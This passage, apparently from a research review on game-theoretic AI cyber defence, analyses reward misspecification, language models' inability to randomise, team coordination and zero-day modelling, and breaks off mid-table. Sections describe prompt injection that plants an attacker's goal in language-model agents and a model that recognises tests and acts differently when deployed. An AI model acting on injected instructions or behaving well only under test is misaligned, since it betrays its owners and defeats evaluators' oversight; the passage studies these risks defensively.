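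Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it. Let $\pi(a,b)$ be the owner's true payoff when the delegate plays $a$ and the opponent plays $b$, and let $\tau$ measure the distortion in the delegate's objective. At $\tau=0$, the effect of a small distortion is

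$$\frac{d\pi}{d\tau}=\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial a}\,a'(0)+\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial b}\,b'(0).$$

The first term is zero because an undistorted delegate has already chosen the best $a$. The second term, the effect through the opponent's reply, is usually not zero, so a small distortion in the right direction raises the payoff. In a zero-sum game, the second term is also zero because the opponent has chosen $b$ to minimise $\pi$, so $\partial\pi/\partial b$ is zero. Zero-sum games are therefore among the exceptions that "almost every" allows for. The main theorem covers games with continuous actions and pure-strategy equilibria, but monitoring games usually need mixed strategies. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of delegation more than any particular design for a defender.

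Both sides can misreport their objectives, and both may end up worse off than if they had been truthful. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people who enter their goals into software that learns by repeated play, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 and earn 1/36 each if both report it truthfully. One firm alone can raise its profit to 1/32 by reporting a cost of 3/8. When both misreport, they settle on reporting 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each. Kolumbus and Nisan also find reasons to misreport in games of opposing interests. This is compatible with the zero-sum result, because players can have opposing interests without their payoffs being equal and opposite.

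An owner can benefit from delegation only if the opponent knows about it. For their main results, Heifetz and colleagues assume that players can observe each other's preferences, although in one example distortion survives when these observations are noisy. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* finds that the strategic effect disappears if firms can't credibly rule out secret agreements with their distributors. If the ransomware attacker doubts that the published reward is the real one and attacks anyway, the owner loses 3 instead of 2.

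### A reward that leaves out three servers

Researchers at the software company Kitware have simulated a case close to that of the omitted database. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used a version of CAGE Challenge 2 with an authentication server, a database server and a front-end web server. They deliberately left these servers out of the contest's usual reward and measured damage to them separately. Their score, adapted from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, weights confidentiality at 0.6 and integrity and availability at 0.2 each.

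The defender trained against an attacker that targeted the omitted servers about half the time, so it had plenty of experience with attacks on them. Against a scripted attacker that wanders through the network looking for those servers, its reward was −588, compared with −3,199 for an agent that only monitors, which is a reduction in loss of more than four fifths. But the damage score for the three omitted servers was 0.61 with both agents.

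Mujtaba and colleagues tried two kinds of correction. One adds a bonus to the reward during training for each action that protects the chosen servers. The other leaves the trained policy alone and adjusts its choices at run time:

$$\pi(a\mid o)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid o)+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a\mid o).$$

Here $o$ is what the defender observes, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the trained policy, and $\pi_{\text{align}}$ gives more probability to actions predicted to come closest to protecting the chosen property. The weight $\alpha$ can be constant or adaptive. The adaptive weight is 1 when the defender observes that a relevant server has been hit and 0 otherwise, so the correction starts one step after the damage.

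For a confidentiality objective on the smallest network, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the damage from 0.61 to 0.29 and lowered the original reward by about 400 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the original reward by another 2,660 points but cut the damage only to 0.27. Like the original reward, the confidentiality objective is incomplete. Some of the remaining damage came from attacks on integrity and availability, which it does not cover.

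They then enlarged the network from 16 to 61 hosts and retrained the defenders. The following results are for the availability objective, which protects all three types of server. Each cell gives the original reward followed by the damage to the critical servers.

| Hosts | Monitoring only | Uncorrected defender | Bonus during training | Adaptive correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3,199 / 0.61 | −588 / 0.61 | −1,146 / 0.01 | −1,842 / 0.08 |
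| 31 | −5,483 / 0.59 | −1,054 / 0.60 | −2,513 / 0.02 | −5,353 / 0.08 |
| 46 | −8,343 / 0.56 | −2,102 / 0.59 | −2,974 / 0.48 | −11,206 / 0.08 |
| 61 | −9,248 / 0.63 | −2,358 / 0.61 | −2,938 / 0.61 | −17,074 / 0.08 |

The stronger of the two training bonuses in the table worked best on the two smaller networks and stopped working on the largest. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that as the number of states and actions grows, the bonus becomes too rare or too diluted for the agent to learn from. The adaptive correction protected the critical servers at every network size.

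The paper describes the adaptive method as a balanced and practical solution, but the original reward fell steeply. With 46 or 61 hosts, the corrected defender scored worse than the agent that never intervened. Restorations can account for at most 500 of the 17,074 points lost, because the reward subtracts at most one point per step for them and an episode has 500 steps. Most of the loss must therefore have come from the attacker's hold on the rest of the network. Whether the correction was worth making depends on how the owner weighs one kind of damage against the other, and neither score includes that weighting.

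The correction's effect on the score also depended heavily on the attacker. Against an attacker that targets only the operational server, the same corrected defender on 61 hosts scored −2,611, slightly better than the uncorrected one's −2,910. Against an attacker that takes a direct route to the critical servers, the correction lowered the score by about 300 points and reduced the damage from 0.69 to 0.14. All of these attackers follow scripts. An attacker that learned the switching rule could compromise a critical server to draw the defender away from the rest of the network, so these results don't establish a worst-case score for the corrected defender.

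The study's alignment score is also a proxy. It measures how often the defender picks an action on the approved list, and it can diverge from the damage. For confidentiality on 61 hosts, the defender with the stronger training bonus had an alignment score of 0.06, and the one with adaptive run-time correction had 0.52. Their damage scores were 0.35 and 0.32, compared with 0.61 for the uncorrected defender. The training bonus prevented nearly as much damage as the run-time correction, although its alignment score alone would suggest that it had almost completely failed.

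Both corrections also require somebody to list the critical servers and say which actions protect them, so neither helps with a server the owner has forgotten. Both can repair an omission the owner has noticed, and the run-time method can do so without retraining.

### Simpler rewards for cyber defenders

Most simulators use rewards that add up many small penalties, each of which sets an exchange rate between different kinds of harm. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared such rewards with much simpler ones. Their main alternative gives the defender a point at each step when no machine is compromised. (In CAGE Challenge 2, where the attacker always has a foothold, it also requires the attacker to be confined to the user subnet.)

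Comparing reward functions requires a measure that doesn't depend on any of them. Bates and colleagues count compromised machines both during and at the end of each step. In many simulators, the attacker can take over a machine and the defender can clean it within a single step, so the usual reward doesn't reflect the compromise.

On a simple chain of 50 machines where the attacker moves first at each step, the best possible average is 0.9 compromised machines. All 25 defenders trained on the simple reward achieved this. The 25 trained on the simulator's detailed reward averaged 10.05, and none reached the optimum. When the order of moves was random, both groups did far worse, averaging 27 and 31.

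The results in CAGE Challenge 2 are more mixed. Against the scripted attacker that heads straight for the operational server, defenders with the simple reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for the standard reward. The attacker gained full control of operational machines 0.33 times per episode instead of 8.12. But it disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03, and in the worst 5% of runs an average of 3.11 machines were compromised instead of 2.02.

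Bates and colleagues consider the simple reward better aligned with security because most intrusions under it stay on user machines. But an owner whose factory stops when the operational server goes down might well prefer the standard reward. The researchers' measure weights a laptop and the operational server equally, so it can't show which reward is better.

Hicks and colleagues similarly recommend in their workshop guidance rewarding the agent for a few goals it can realistically reach. Hicks and Bates worked on both papers, so the agreement between the papers isn't independent support.

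Even a simple reward can omit something important. A defender rewarded only for clean machines can score well by cutting everyone off. *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025) includes quality of service in its definition of a win, so that, with one exception, isolating compromised hosts is not enough. By contrast, *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports that agents with extra shaped rewards scored −6,300 in CAGE Challenge 4, only 5% better than an agent that did nothing, while the paper's own design was 69% better. The paper suggests that the shaped rewards probably missed part of the contest's objectives, particularly keeping services available to users. The large action space may also have contributed to the low score.

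Language models can also write rewards. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) asks a model how to make the attacker "more aggressive" and the defender "more proactive", and builds rewards from the answers. These prompts describe a style of play but don't state what the owner would lose if a particular machine were compromised, and a model without that information has to guess it.

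### Hosts and defenders that change sides

So far the defender's objective has been wrong but fixed. If the defender is a language model, an attacker may be able to change that objective during the game. Lanier and colleagues model a related problem in the Agentic Network Security Game, whose hosts are language-model agents that process work and pass messages to each other. The attacker uses prompt injection, planting instructions in content that an agent reads, rather than breaking into a host. The agent then pursues the attacker's goal as well as its own task.

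The attacker chooses which goal to plant and how. It can add the goal alongside the legitimate task, in which case the task still finishes normally and the attack leaves little evidence. Or it can redirect one of the agent's tool calls, which does more damage but is easier to detect. A subverted agent can also pass the attacker's instructions to other agents through its output.

The defender can audit an agent, give it fresh instructions, reset it or cut its connections. Audits are noisy, though they detect an attacker's goal more easily when the goal is more valuable, and a reset erases the agent's accumulated context. The attacker can't see resets and has to probe to find out which agents it still controls.

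Formally, this game has two players, the attacker and the defender. The hosts have no payoffs of their own. Each host is benign or malicious, which is part of the network's state, like an infection. The attacker gains the value of the goals it gets executed, and the defender loses the value of the corrupted work. These values need not be equal, so the game is general-sum.

The same device could represent an attack on the AI defender, which the published game doesn't include. Suppose that in the two-machine network an injected instruction succeeds one time in ten and makes the defender leave the database unmonitored. If the attacker can tell whether it has worked, the owner loses 3 when it succeeds and 0.75 otherwise, an average of 0.975. The owner can calculate this average because the model includes the attack and the subverted defender does what the attacker wants.

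A defender with stable aims of its own is a third player, and the minimax theorem has no counterpart for three players. In the earlier case with the omitted database, the defender cares only about the web server, while the attacker and the owner value the database at 3 and the web server at 1. The attacker always hits the database, which leaves the defender indifferent between its options, so the owner's loss can be anywhere from 0.75 to 3, depending on the equilibrium. The owner's benchmark is 0.75 if it treats the defender as loyal and 3 if it treats the defender as the attacker's accomplice, but a defender that shares only some of the owner's interests is neither.

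Zero-sum games with three players can have every difficulty that two-player zero-sum games avoid, because any general-sum game can be made zero-sum by adding a bystander who makes no choices and receives whatever makes the payoffs total zero. In Nash's example, two players get 1 each for matching and lose 10 each for failing to match. With a bystander added, the pair still has one equilibrium in which each gets 1 and another in which both toss coins and lose 4.5 each on average.

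### Commitment by a model that recognises tests

By 2026, evaluators had found that some language models can recognise a test and behave differently in one, which undermines the commitment that a frozen policy is meant to provide. In game terms, such a model still has a single strategy, which specifies what to do when there are signs of a test and what to do otherwise, but the tester has seen only the first part.

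Suppose a defender recognises nine tests in ten. When it does, it plays the minimax mixture, and the rest of the time it never monitors the database. Against an attacker who always hits the database, its average loss in testing is

$$0.9\times 0.75+0.1\times 3=0.975.$$

In live use the loss is 3, and more test runs would only make the tester more confident in the test average of 0.975. The individual runs are better evidence than the average. A minimax defender would monitor the database in about three quarters of them, whatever the test looked like, but this defender would never monitor it in the tests it failed to recognise.

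An agent can behave differently in a simulator and in the real world without intending to deceive anyone. Hicks and colleagues warn that agents can learn from artefacts of a simulator, and so perform very well there but unpredictably in the real world. If a reinforcement learner's good behaviour depends on such an artefact, it will stop behaving that way when the artefact is missing.

A minimax defence in a zero-sum game requires the live policy to be the tested one, but it doesn't depend on what the attacker believes about that policy. Deterrence also requires attackers to believe that the defender will follow the policy. If a defender refused every ransom in published tests and then paid one in live use, attackers would have little reason to believe the next refusal.

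### Getting the owner's losses back into the game

An owner who can't state the right objective may be able to state a set that contains it. The defender then looks for the mixture $x$ and the smallest $v$ such that

$$L_\theta(x,j)\le v\quad\text{for every attack } j \text{ and every objective } \theta \text{ in the set}.$$

With finitely many objectives, this is still a linear program. It is equivalent to letting the attacker choose the objective along with the attack, so the minimax guarantee again holds for every objective in the set. The previous section used the same idea for uncertainty about the attacker's aims. Suppose the database is worth between 1 and 3 and the web server between 1 and 2. The worst case is at the top of both ranges, so the defender plans for 3 and 2 and monitors the database with probability 3/5. The owner can't lose more than 1.2 on average. If the true values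 are 3 and 1, the owner's average loss is up to 0.45 higher than if the defender had known them.

The objectives have to share a unit, or the one with the biggest numbers will dominate. They must also cover machines nobody has thought about, which suggests giving every unlisted machine a minimum value. In the two-machine network, a minimum of 1/2 for the forgotten database reduces the owner's worst case from 3 to 2, and a minimum of 1 reduces it to 1.5. On a larger network, a low minimum may achieve nothing. The printer worth 1/2 got no monitoring because its value was below the value of the game, and a forgotten server with a minimum of 1/2 would get none either.

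Asking the owner to compare losses can narrow the set of possible objectives. The first question could be whether the owner would rather lose the database once or the web server three times, and each answer would determine the next comparison. With two machines, the defender needs only the ratio of their values, and a rough estimate can be enough. Once the answers show that the database is worth between two and four times as much as the web server, a defender that plans for a ratio of four has a worst-case loss of 0.8 anywhere in that range, while one that plans for two could lose 1.33. In a zero-sum game, the owner has no reason to answer untruthfully, because giving the defender a wrong objective can't help. With other payoffs, the owner may have a reason to, for example to get a defender that is more averse to paying ransoms than the owner is.

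Mujtaba and colleagues list learning from human feedback as future work. Its weakness in this setting is that it depends on which questions the owner is asked. The owner's answers can correct the relative value of two servers, but they won't reveal a third server that no comparison includes.

Scoring the defender on the owner's losses instead of its own reward can expose an error in that reward before deployment, though it does not improve the defender. Hicks and colleagues recommend recording which hosts the attacker reaches and how often, alongside the average reward, and the damage score in the Kitware study shows how much this can reveal. To find the owner's worst case, the tester must also train the red agent on the owner's losses. The tester can then compare the worst case under the proxy reward with the worst case under the owner's losses, in common units.

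This comparison fails if the test's list of losses leaves out the same items as the reward function. Whoever writes that list should therefore work from the owner's inventory and records of past incidents, not from the reward function they are checking.

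## Defenders that cannot randomise, remember or coordinate

Even when the owner states the right objective, the defender must carry out the minimax strategy by drawing a plan at random and following it for the whole run. AI agents often can't do this, especially when several of them share the defence.

### Right frequencies, wrong order

In the two-machine network, where the database is worth 3 and the web server 1, the minimax defender monitors the database three quarters of the time and loses 0.75 per round on average. A defender can match that frequency and still be predictable to an attacker who learns after each round which machine the defender monitored.

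| How the defender chooses | Share of rounds on the database | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random draws | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| One web-server round, randomly placed, in every four | 3/4 | 1.125 |
| Fixed cycle of three database rounds and one web-server round | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| Always the database | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who has seen the defender monitor the database for the first three rounds of a block knows that the defender will monitor the web server next, and attacks the database. Both patterns lose more than always monitoring the database, so mixing badly can be worse than not mixing. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that a fully predictable defender's result is only an average over fixed configurations, which can't beat the best of them.

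### Language models asked to mix

A conventional reinforcement learner outputs a probability for each action, and separate code samples an action from those probabilities. A language model has to write its choice as text. It samples each token at random, but the token probabilities may not match those of the strategy it is meant to follow.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested whether LLMs can randomise a security patrol. In 1,024 separate calls, they told each of three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often each server is inspected should succeed 75% of the time against a uniform patrol, but would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time against these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server in 70% of calls and another in 30%, and almost never inspected the other two.

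When asked to randomise, models tend to give the most likely answer every time. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with probability 49%, and the models nearly always answered "0". Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum, which should make its output more varied, had almost no effect. In a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the models worked out the right probabilities in their reasoning but did not follow them.

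The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to make it worse at randomising. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that tuned models sampled worse than their own base models in every family they could compare. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew their move probabilities. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 49.4% of rounds without Meta's tuning and 67.1% with it, while a player choosing uniformly at random would lose a third.

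*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) separates choosing a mixture from carrying it out. Six current models played a form of matching pennies in which the experimenter raised one player's prize for one of the two matches. That player's equilibrium mixture stays at 50–50, because it must keep the opponent indifferent and the opponent's prizes have not changed. With reasoning switched on, all six models went for the bigger prize, doing so in 95% to 99.7% of replies at the highest setting. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human players did the same. A defender with this habit weighs its own stakes when it should weigh the attacker's, which determine the Nash defence in single-target security games.

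Average choice frequencies can hide a failure to randomise. When the two prizes were equal, the models chose each action about half the time overall, but only because Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed them. The three commercial models each took the first-listed action in at least 348 of 360 replies. A tester who shuffles the list of hosts between runs could therefore record a perfect mixture from a defender whose choices anyone with the prompt could predict.

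When shown their earlier choices, the models produced patterns like those in the table above. Asked to pick an option with probability 1/3, Gemma 4 picked it exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-decision sequences. Independent draws would give that count in about 12 of the 48. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* that larger open models came close to the 50–50 frequencies of matching pennies by alternating, which left them exploitable from one round to the next.

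*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) solved 27 computer-generated card games exactly and found that frontier models broke even with equilibrium play. This doesn't show that the models are hard to exploit. The defender that always monitors the database also breaks even with the equilibrium attacker, yet it is exploitable.

### What a random number generator fixes

The obvious remedy is to give the model random numbers from outside. In the task where Foster stated the probabilities, a random number tool cut the models' average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what perfect sampling would give.

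In the game, though, four of the six models stayed exploitable even with the tool. An opponent who had studied their choices could earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Some models stopped using the tool when they needed it. Gemma 4, for example, requested a random number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal but in only 7% when they weren't. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning kept using the tool but played the wrong mixture in one of the two roles. Foster suggests prescribing the probabilities where they are known. An owner could go further and have ordinary code pick the plan at random, so the model only has to carry it out.

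The numbers must also be random in practice. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the models called a standard random function. Each call started a new session, and the results kept repeating, probably because every session began from the same seed. Seeding from the clock helped, but the models did not always do it when told to. Gu and colleagues propose a sampler that keeps its state between calls.

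Asking the model to invent its own random number is no substitute. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, requested six numbers between 1 and 49 about 200 times from each of six deployed systems. GPT-5.6 Luna returned only eight different tickets, and each system's favourite made up between 22.5% and 68% of its answers. (The study did not rule out cached replies.)

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) got better results by having a model write a long random string and compute its choice from the characters. A long string can contain enough randomness even if every character is somewhat biased. A model using this method roughly broke even in rock-paper-scissors against ten bots built to exploit patterns, but lost when given ordinary prompts. The method works less well with small models, or if the model uses only the first few characters. An attacker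 who can read the model's reasoning would also see the random choice.

### Teams without a shared coin

A team needs more than separate random numbers for each agent. Suppose two blue agents each choose host A or host B, and an attack fails only if both choose the attacked host, perhaps because one has to isolate it while the other restores it. The owner loses 1 if the attack succeeds.

If the agents share one coin toss, they go to the same random host and stop half of all attacks, but if each tosses its own coin, both are at the attacked host only a quarter of the time. No other pair of independent mixtures guarantees more. When the agents choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they stop $pq$ of the attacks on A and $(1-p)(1-q)$ of those on B. The product of these rates is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller rate is at most 1/4.

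An attacker who has to commit first can do no better than toss a coin, because the agents would both go to whichever host it favoured. They then stop half the attacks. If $y$ is the probability that the attacker hits A, the owner's losses are

$$\min_{p,q}\max_y L=\tfrac34\;>\;\tfrac12=\max_y\min_{p,q}L.$$

For two players, the minimax theorem makes the most the defence can guarantee equal to the least the attacker can hold it to. Its proof assumes the defence can put any probabilities on the four joint plans, including 1/2 on "both at A" and 1/2 on "both at B", and agents that randomise independently can't produce that combination. The gap between the two values widens with the size of the team. If five agents all had to be at the attacked host to stop an attack, a shared coin would still stop half the attacks, but separate coins would stop one in 32.

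Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium in 1997 to describe the best that an uncoordinated team can do. Each member randomises independently, using the mixtures that together give the team its highest guaranteed payoff. In the example, each agent tosses a fair coin and the team stops a quarter of attacks. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that this payoff is unique and that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that there is no limit to how much worse the worst Nash equilibrium can be.

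Team-maxmin strategies are also intractable to compute, even with three players, according to *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024), which adds that standard learning methods may fail to converge to a mixed equilibrium in games where each player has two actions. Researchers have therefore turned to teams that agree on a joint random plan beforehand, according to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026). Software agents can do this easily, because their owner can load the same secret seed into each one before the run.

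This affects how developers deploy the results of double oracle in benchmarks such as CAGE Challenge 4, which has five blue agents. If the algorithm treats the team as one player, its solution is a mixture of joint policies, and all five agents have to draw the same one. In the two-host game, the solution puts both agents at A half the time and both at B the other half. If the agents draw independently, they stop a quarter of the attacks instead of the half that the developer measured.

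A shared seed doesn't help agents that see different parts of the network. Suppose the first agent gets an alert that identifies the attacked host and the second sees nothing. The first agent goes to the right host, but the second can only guess, so the team stops half the attacks with or without a shared seed. A one-bit message would let the team stop them all. The 8-bit messages in CAGE Challenge 4 would be enough here, but they can't describe everything an agent sees in its subnet. The team may therefore be unable to match a benchmark calculated for one defender that sees the whole network.

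Copies of one language model might coordinate by accident, by all preferring the first host on the list, but an attacker who knew this would hit the other host. Shared habits also weaken teams in which one alert agent is enough to stop an attack. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a standard formula for a flaw that escapes both the model that writes software and the model that checks it. Applied to two defenders that miss a given attack $x$ with probabilities $b(x)$ and $t(x)$, it gives

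$$P_{\text{escape}}=\mathbb E[b]\,\mathbb E[t]+\operatorname{Cov}(b,t).$$

If two defenders each miss one attack in ten and their errors are unrelated, one attack in 100 gets past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Ghanem treats the idea that models used for building, defending and testing share blind spots as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured it across all three roles.

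### Defenders that forget

A player has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has seen and done. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a player can do equally well by picking a whole plan at random at the start or by randomising independently at each move (a behavioural strategy). *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) explains that this equivalence does not hold for a forgetful player, which can't follow a plan it no longer remembers.

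*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) points out that a team of agents resembles one forgetful player. The two agents in the example could be replaced by a single defender that must spend two steps on the attacked host to stop an attack. By the second step, it has forgotten which host it chose in the first. If it picks a host at random, independently at each step, it can still guarantee stopping only a quarter of attacks.

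Unlike the team game, the game with a single defender has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. In the team, neither agent can gain by changing its own coin while the attacker and the other agent keep tossing theirs. The single defender controls both steps, so against a coin-tossing attacker it does better to choose A both times, which stops half the attacks. The attacker then always hits B, and the defender responds by moving both steps to B. Whatever mixture the attacker plays, the defender's best reply is to put both steps on one host with certainty, which the attacker can always exploit.

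*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a test for a class of games that includes this one. The test is to restore the player's memory, find the equilibria, and check whether in at least one of them the player acts the same way in all the situations it couldn't tell apart without that memory. This game fails because a defender with its memory restored always repeats its first choice, and so acts differently after A than after B.

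Language-model agents can forget in this way because their record of a run is the text in their context window, which has a fixed size. Once the log outgrows the window, the software around the model has to drop or summarise the oldest entries. An agent that loses its record of which host it isolated is in the same position as the forgetful defender. If each decision is a separate call with no log, the agent can't tell whether it has already taken the first step. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls this absentmindedness.

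A small external record can make up for much of this loss. In the example, storing one bit, the first host chosen, doubles the share of attacks the defender can be sure of stopping, from a quarter to a half. The record should hold the plan that outside code has drawn at random, because a model that makes each new draw itself from a log of its past choices may start filling quotas, as Gemma 4 did. Developers of reinforcement learners can avoid the problem by drawing one trained policy at random at the start of a run and loading only that one, so that the software stores the choice.

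### Attackers who make mistakes

The theorem's worst case assumes an attacker who always finds the best response. Quantal response models allow for mistakes. In the common logit version, an attacker with expected gain $g_j$ from target $j$ chooses it with probability

$$\Pr(j)=\frac{e^{\lambda g_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda g_k}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the attacker picks targets at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, its choices approach a perfect best response. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the equilibrium version. *Beyond Best Response* traces its use in security to the PASAQ algorithm, which ran in the deployed PROTECT system.

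In the two-machine network, a defender who knows $\lambda$ can reduce its loss below the minimax value of 0.75 by monitoring the database more often, because an attacker who makes mistakes won't always switch to the web server.

| Defence tuned to | Probability of monitoring the database | Loss to that attacker | Loss to a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
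| $\lambda=4$ | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Perfect attacker (minimax) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=4$, the tuned defence increases the loss to a perfect attacker, compared with the minimax defence, by about twice as much as it reduces the loss to an erring one. The tuned defence is therefore the better choice only if the chance of meeting a perfect attacker is below about a third.

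Errors matter more when the payoffs are not opposed. With the defence fitted to the spammer, the owner loses only 0.25 if the spammer breaks its tie by hitting the web server. A logit spammer would split its attacks evenly, because both targets are worth the same to it, and the owner would lose 1.25. With the minimax defence, the owner would have lost no more than 0.75. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a more cautious method called MATCH, which limits what the defender can lose when the attacker deviates from its best choice, without modelling the attacker's errors. *Beyond Best Response* notes that robust methods can beat quantal ones if the estimate of the attacker's rationality is wrong.

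The logit rule may also fit AI attackers poorly. It predicts an even split between equally good options, but the models Foster tested nearly always chose the one listed first. A defender who knew the order of the attacker's list could exploit this, but would lose the advantage if the attacker shuffled the list.

Some models already try to exploit weaker opponents. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) offered models a ready-made random move in a game where uniform random play is an equilibrium. Stronger models were more likely to use it when the prompt told them about the equilibrium, but they dropped it against weaker opponents to exploit their habits.

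Such attempts can backfire even against very simple opponents. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, play a version of rock-paper-scissors against two bots that followed fixed rules. The models beat one bot by an average of 14.6 points but lost by 15.6 to the other, which human players beat by 24.7. Equilibrium play would have broken even with both bots on average.

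## Attacks and faults that the model leaves out

A minimax defence limits the loss only from attacks that the game lists. Suppose the two-machine network also contains an old backup server worth 5, which nobody entered in the model. The defender solves the game it was given, so it monitors the database with probability 3/4, the web server with probability 1/4 and the backup server never. The owner's expected loss from an attack on each machine is its value times the probability that the defender is watching something else:

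$$3\left(1-\tfrac34\right)=0.75,\qquad 1\left(1-\tfrac14\right)=0.75,\qquad 5\,(1-0)=5.$$

The guarantee of 0.75 still holds for the first two attacks, but an attacker who finds the backup server takes 5 every time. One monitor could not have prevented all of that loss even if the model had listed the server. The defender would then have monitored the server with probability 5/8 and the database with probability 3/8, for a worst-case loss of 1.875. The omission therefore raises the worst-case loss by 3.125. No calculation within the listed game can put an upper limit on this increase, because the defender's strategy and the reported value would be the same if the backup server were worth 500.

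An unlisted method can also defeat the defence of a listed machine. An attacker with an exploit that the monitor can't detect can take the database every time, and the owner loses 3.

When a reward omits a server, a tester can still expose damage to it by scoring attacks by how much the owner loses. But if the simulator leaves out an attack, neither a better reward nor longer training will produce it.

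### Unknown exploits as hidden moves

A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability that the defender doesn't yet know about. In the simulator CyGym, Lanier and Vorobeychik represent zero-days as moves that only the attacker can see. Both players know a list of ordinary exploits and a probability distribution $D_z$ over other exploits that might exist. The game draws an exploit $z$ from this distribution and reveals it to the attacker alone. The attacker's policy can depend on $z$, but the defender has to choose one policy $\pi_d$ that does well on average:

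$$\max_{\pi_d}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim D_z}\big[U_d(\pi_d,\pi_a;z)\big],$$

where $U_d$ is the defender's payoff and $\pi_a$ the attacker's policy. Once the attacker uses the exploit, the defender adds it to the known list. The solution is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can raise its expected payoff given what it knows.

This turns an unknown attack into a known risk, but the distribution must still be defined over a specified set of exploits. CyGym describes an exploit by features such as the operating system and software versions it affects. Lanier and Vorobeychik argue that a shared distribution is a mild assumption because it can be uniform, but even a uniform distribution gives zero probability to anything those features can't describe, such as a bribed administrator. The defender also optimises an average, so one rare exploit could cause a loss far greater than the expected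 loss at equilibrium.

The case study, based on the Volt Typhoon intrusions, starts with 10 devices and runs for 30 steps. The network consists of Windows servers, including three domain controllers, which manage logins for the rest. The attacker starts with 40% of the active hosts compromised and permanently owns five more devices. If it captures a domain controller, all its later exploits succeed. Devices join and leave at random. The defender sees each device's configuration and a score for unusual activity, but not whether the attacker controls it. The defender can scan, clean or update machines, block connections, or restore the network from a saved state.

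In one set of runs, the attacker had one exploit that both sides knew about and one zero-day. The table shows how four defences performed against an attacker playing its strategy from the computed equilibrium.

| Defence | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 612 | −32 |
| Random actions | 645 | −73 |
| None | 954 | −108 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset every 30 | 780 | −1,500 |

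The equilibrium defence cut the attacker's payoff by about a third compared with no defence. The fixed schedule also reduced it, but the defender had to give up far more. An attacker that did nothing still got 240 against the equilibrium defence, presumably because it held machines from the start.

The other three defences may be weaker than the table suggests, because nobody trained a new attacker against them. Against random defence, for example, an attacker that acted at random earned 712, more than the equilibrium attacker's 645. The runs also don't show how much the zero-day was worth, because Lanier and Vorobeychik valued the defender's work differently in the runs without it.

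They then varied how many exploits the zero-day could be drawn from. When the network had a fixed number of flaws, a longer list helped the defender, because the attacker's one exploit was less likely to work on any given device. When the number of flaws grew with the list, the attacker did better. Knowing which exploit the attacker had helped the defender most when the list was short.

### Attackers on unfamiliar networks

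Even an equilibrium policy may suit only one network. In CyGym, the equilibrium defender scanned less often as the network grew because each scan covered a smaller share of the hosts, even though the attacker was compromising more devices. Trained attackers can fail after much smaller changes.

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests attackers on a network where only the addresses have changed. The attackers had 100 steps to find data on a server and copy it out of a simulated company network that had no active defender. Those that needed training practised on five versions of the network with different address ranges. All the attackers then faced a sixth version, with new addresses but the same machines, connections and rules.

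| Attacker | Success with new addresses |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 6% |
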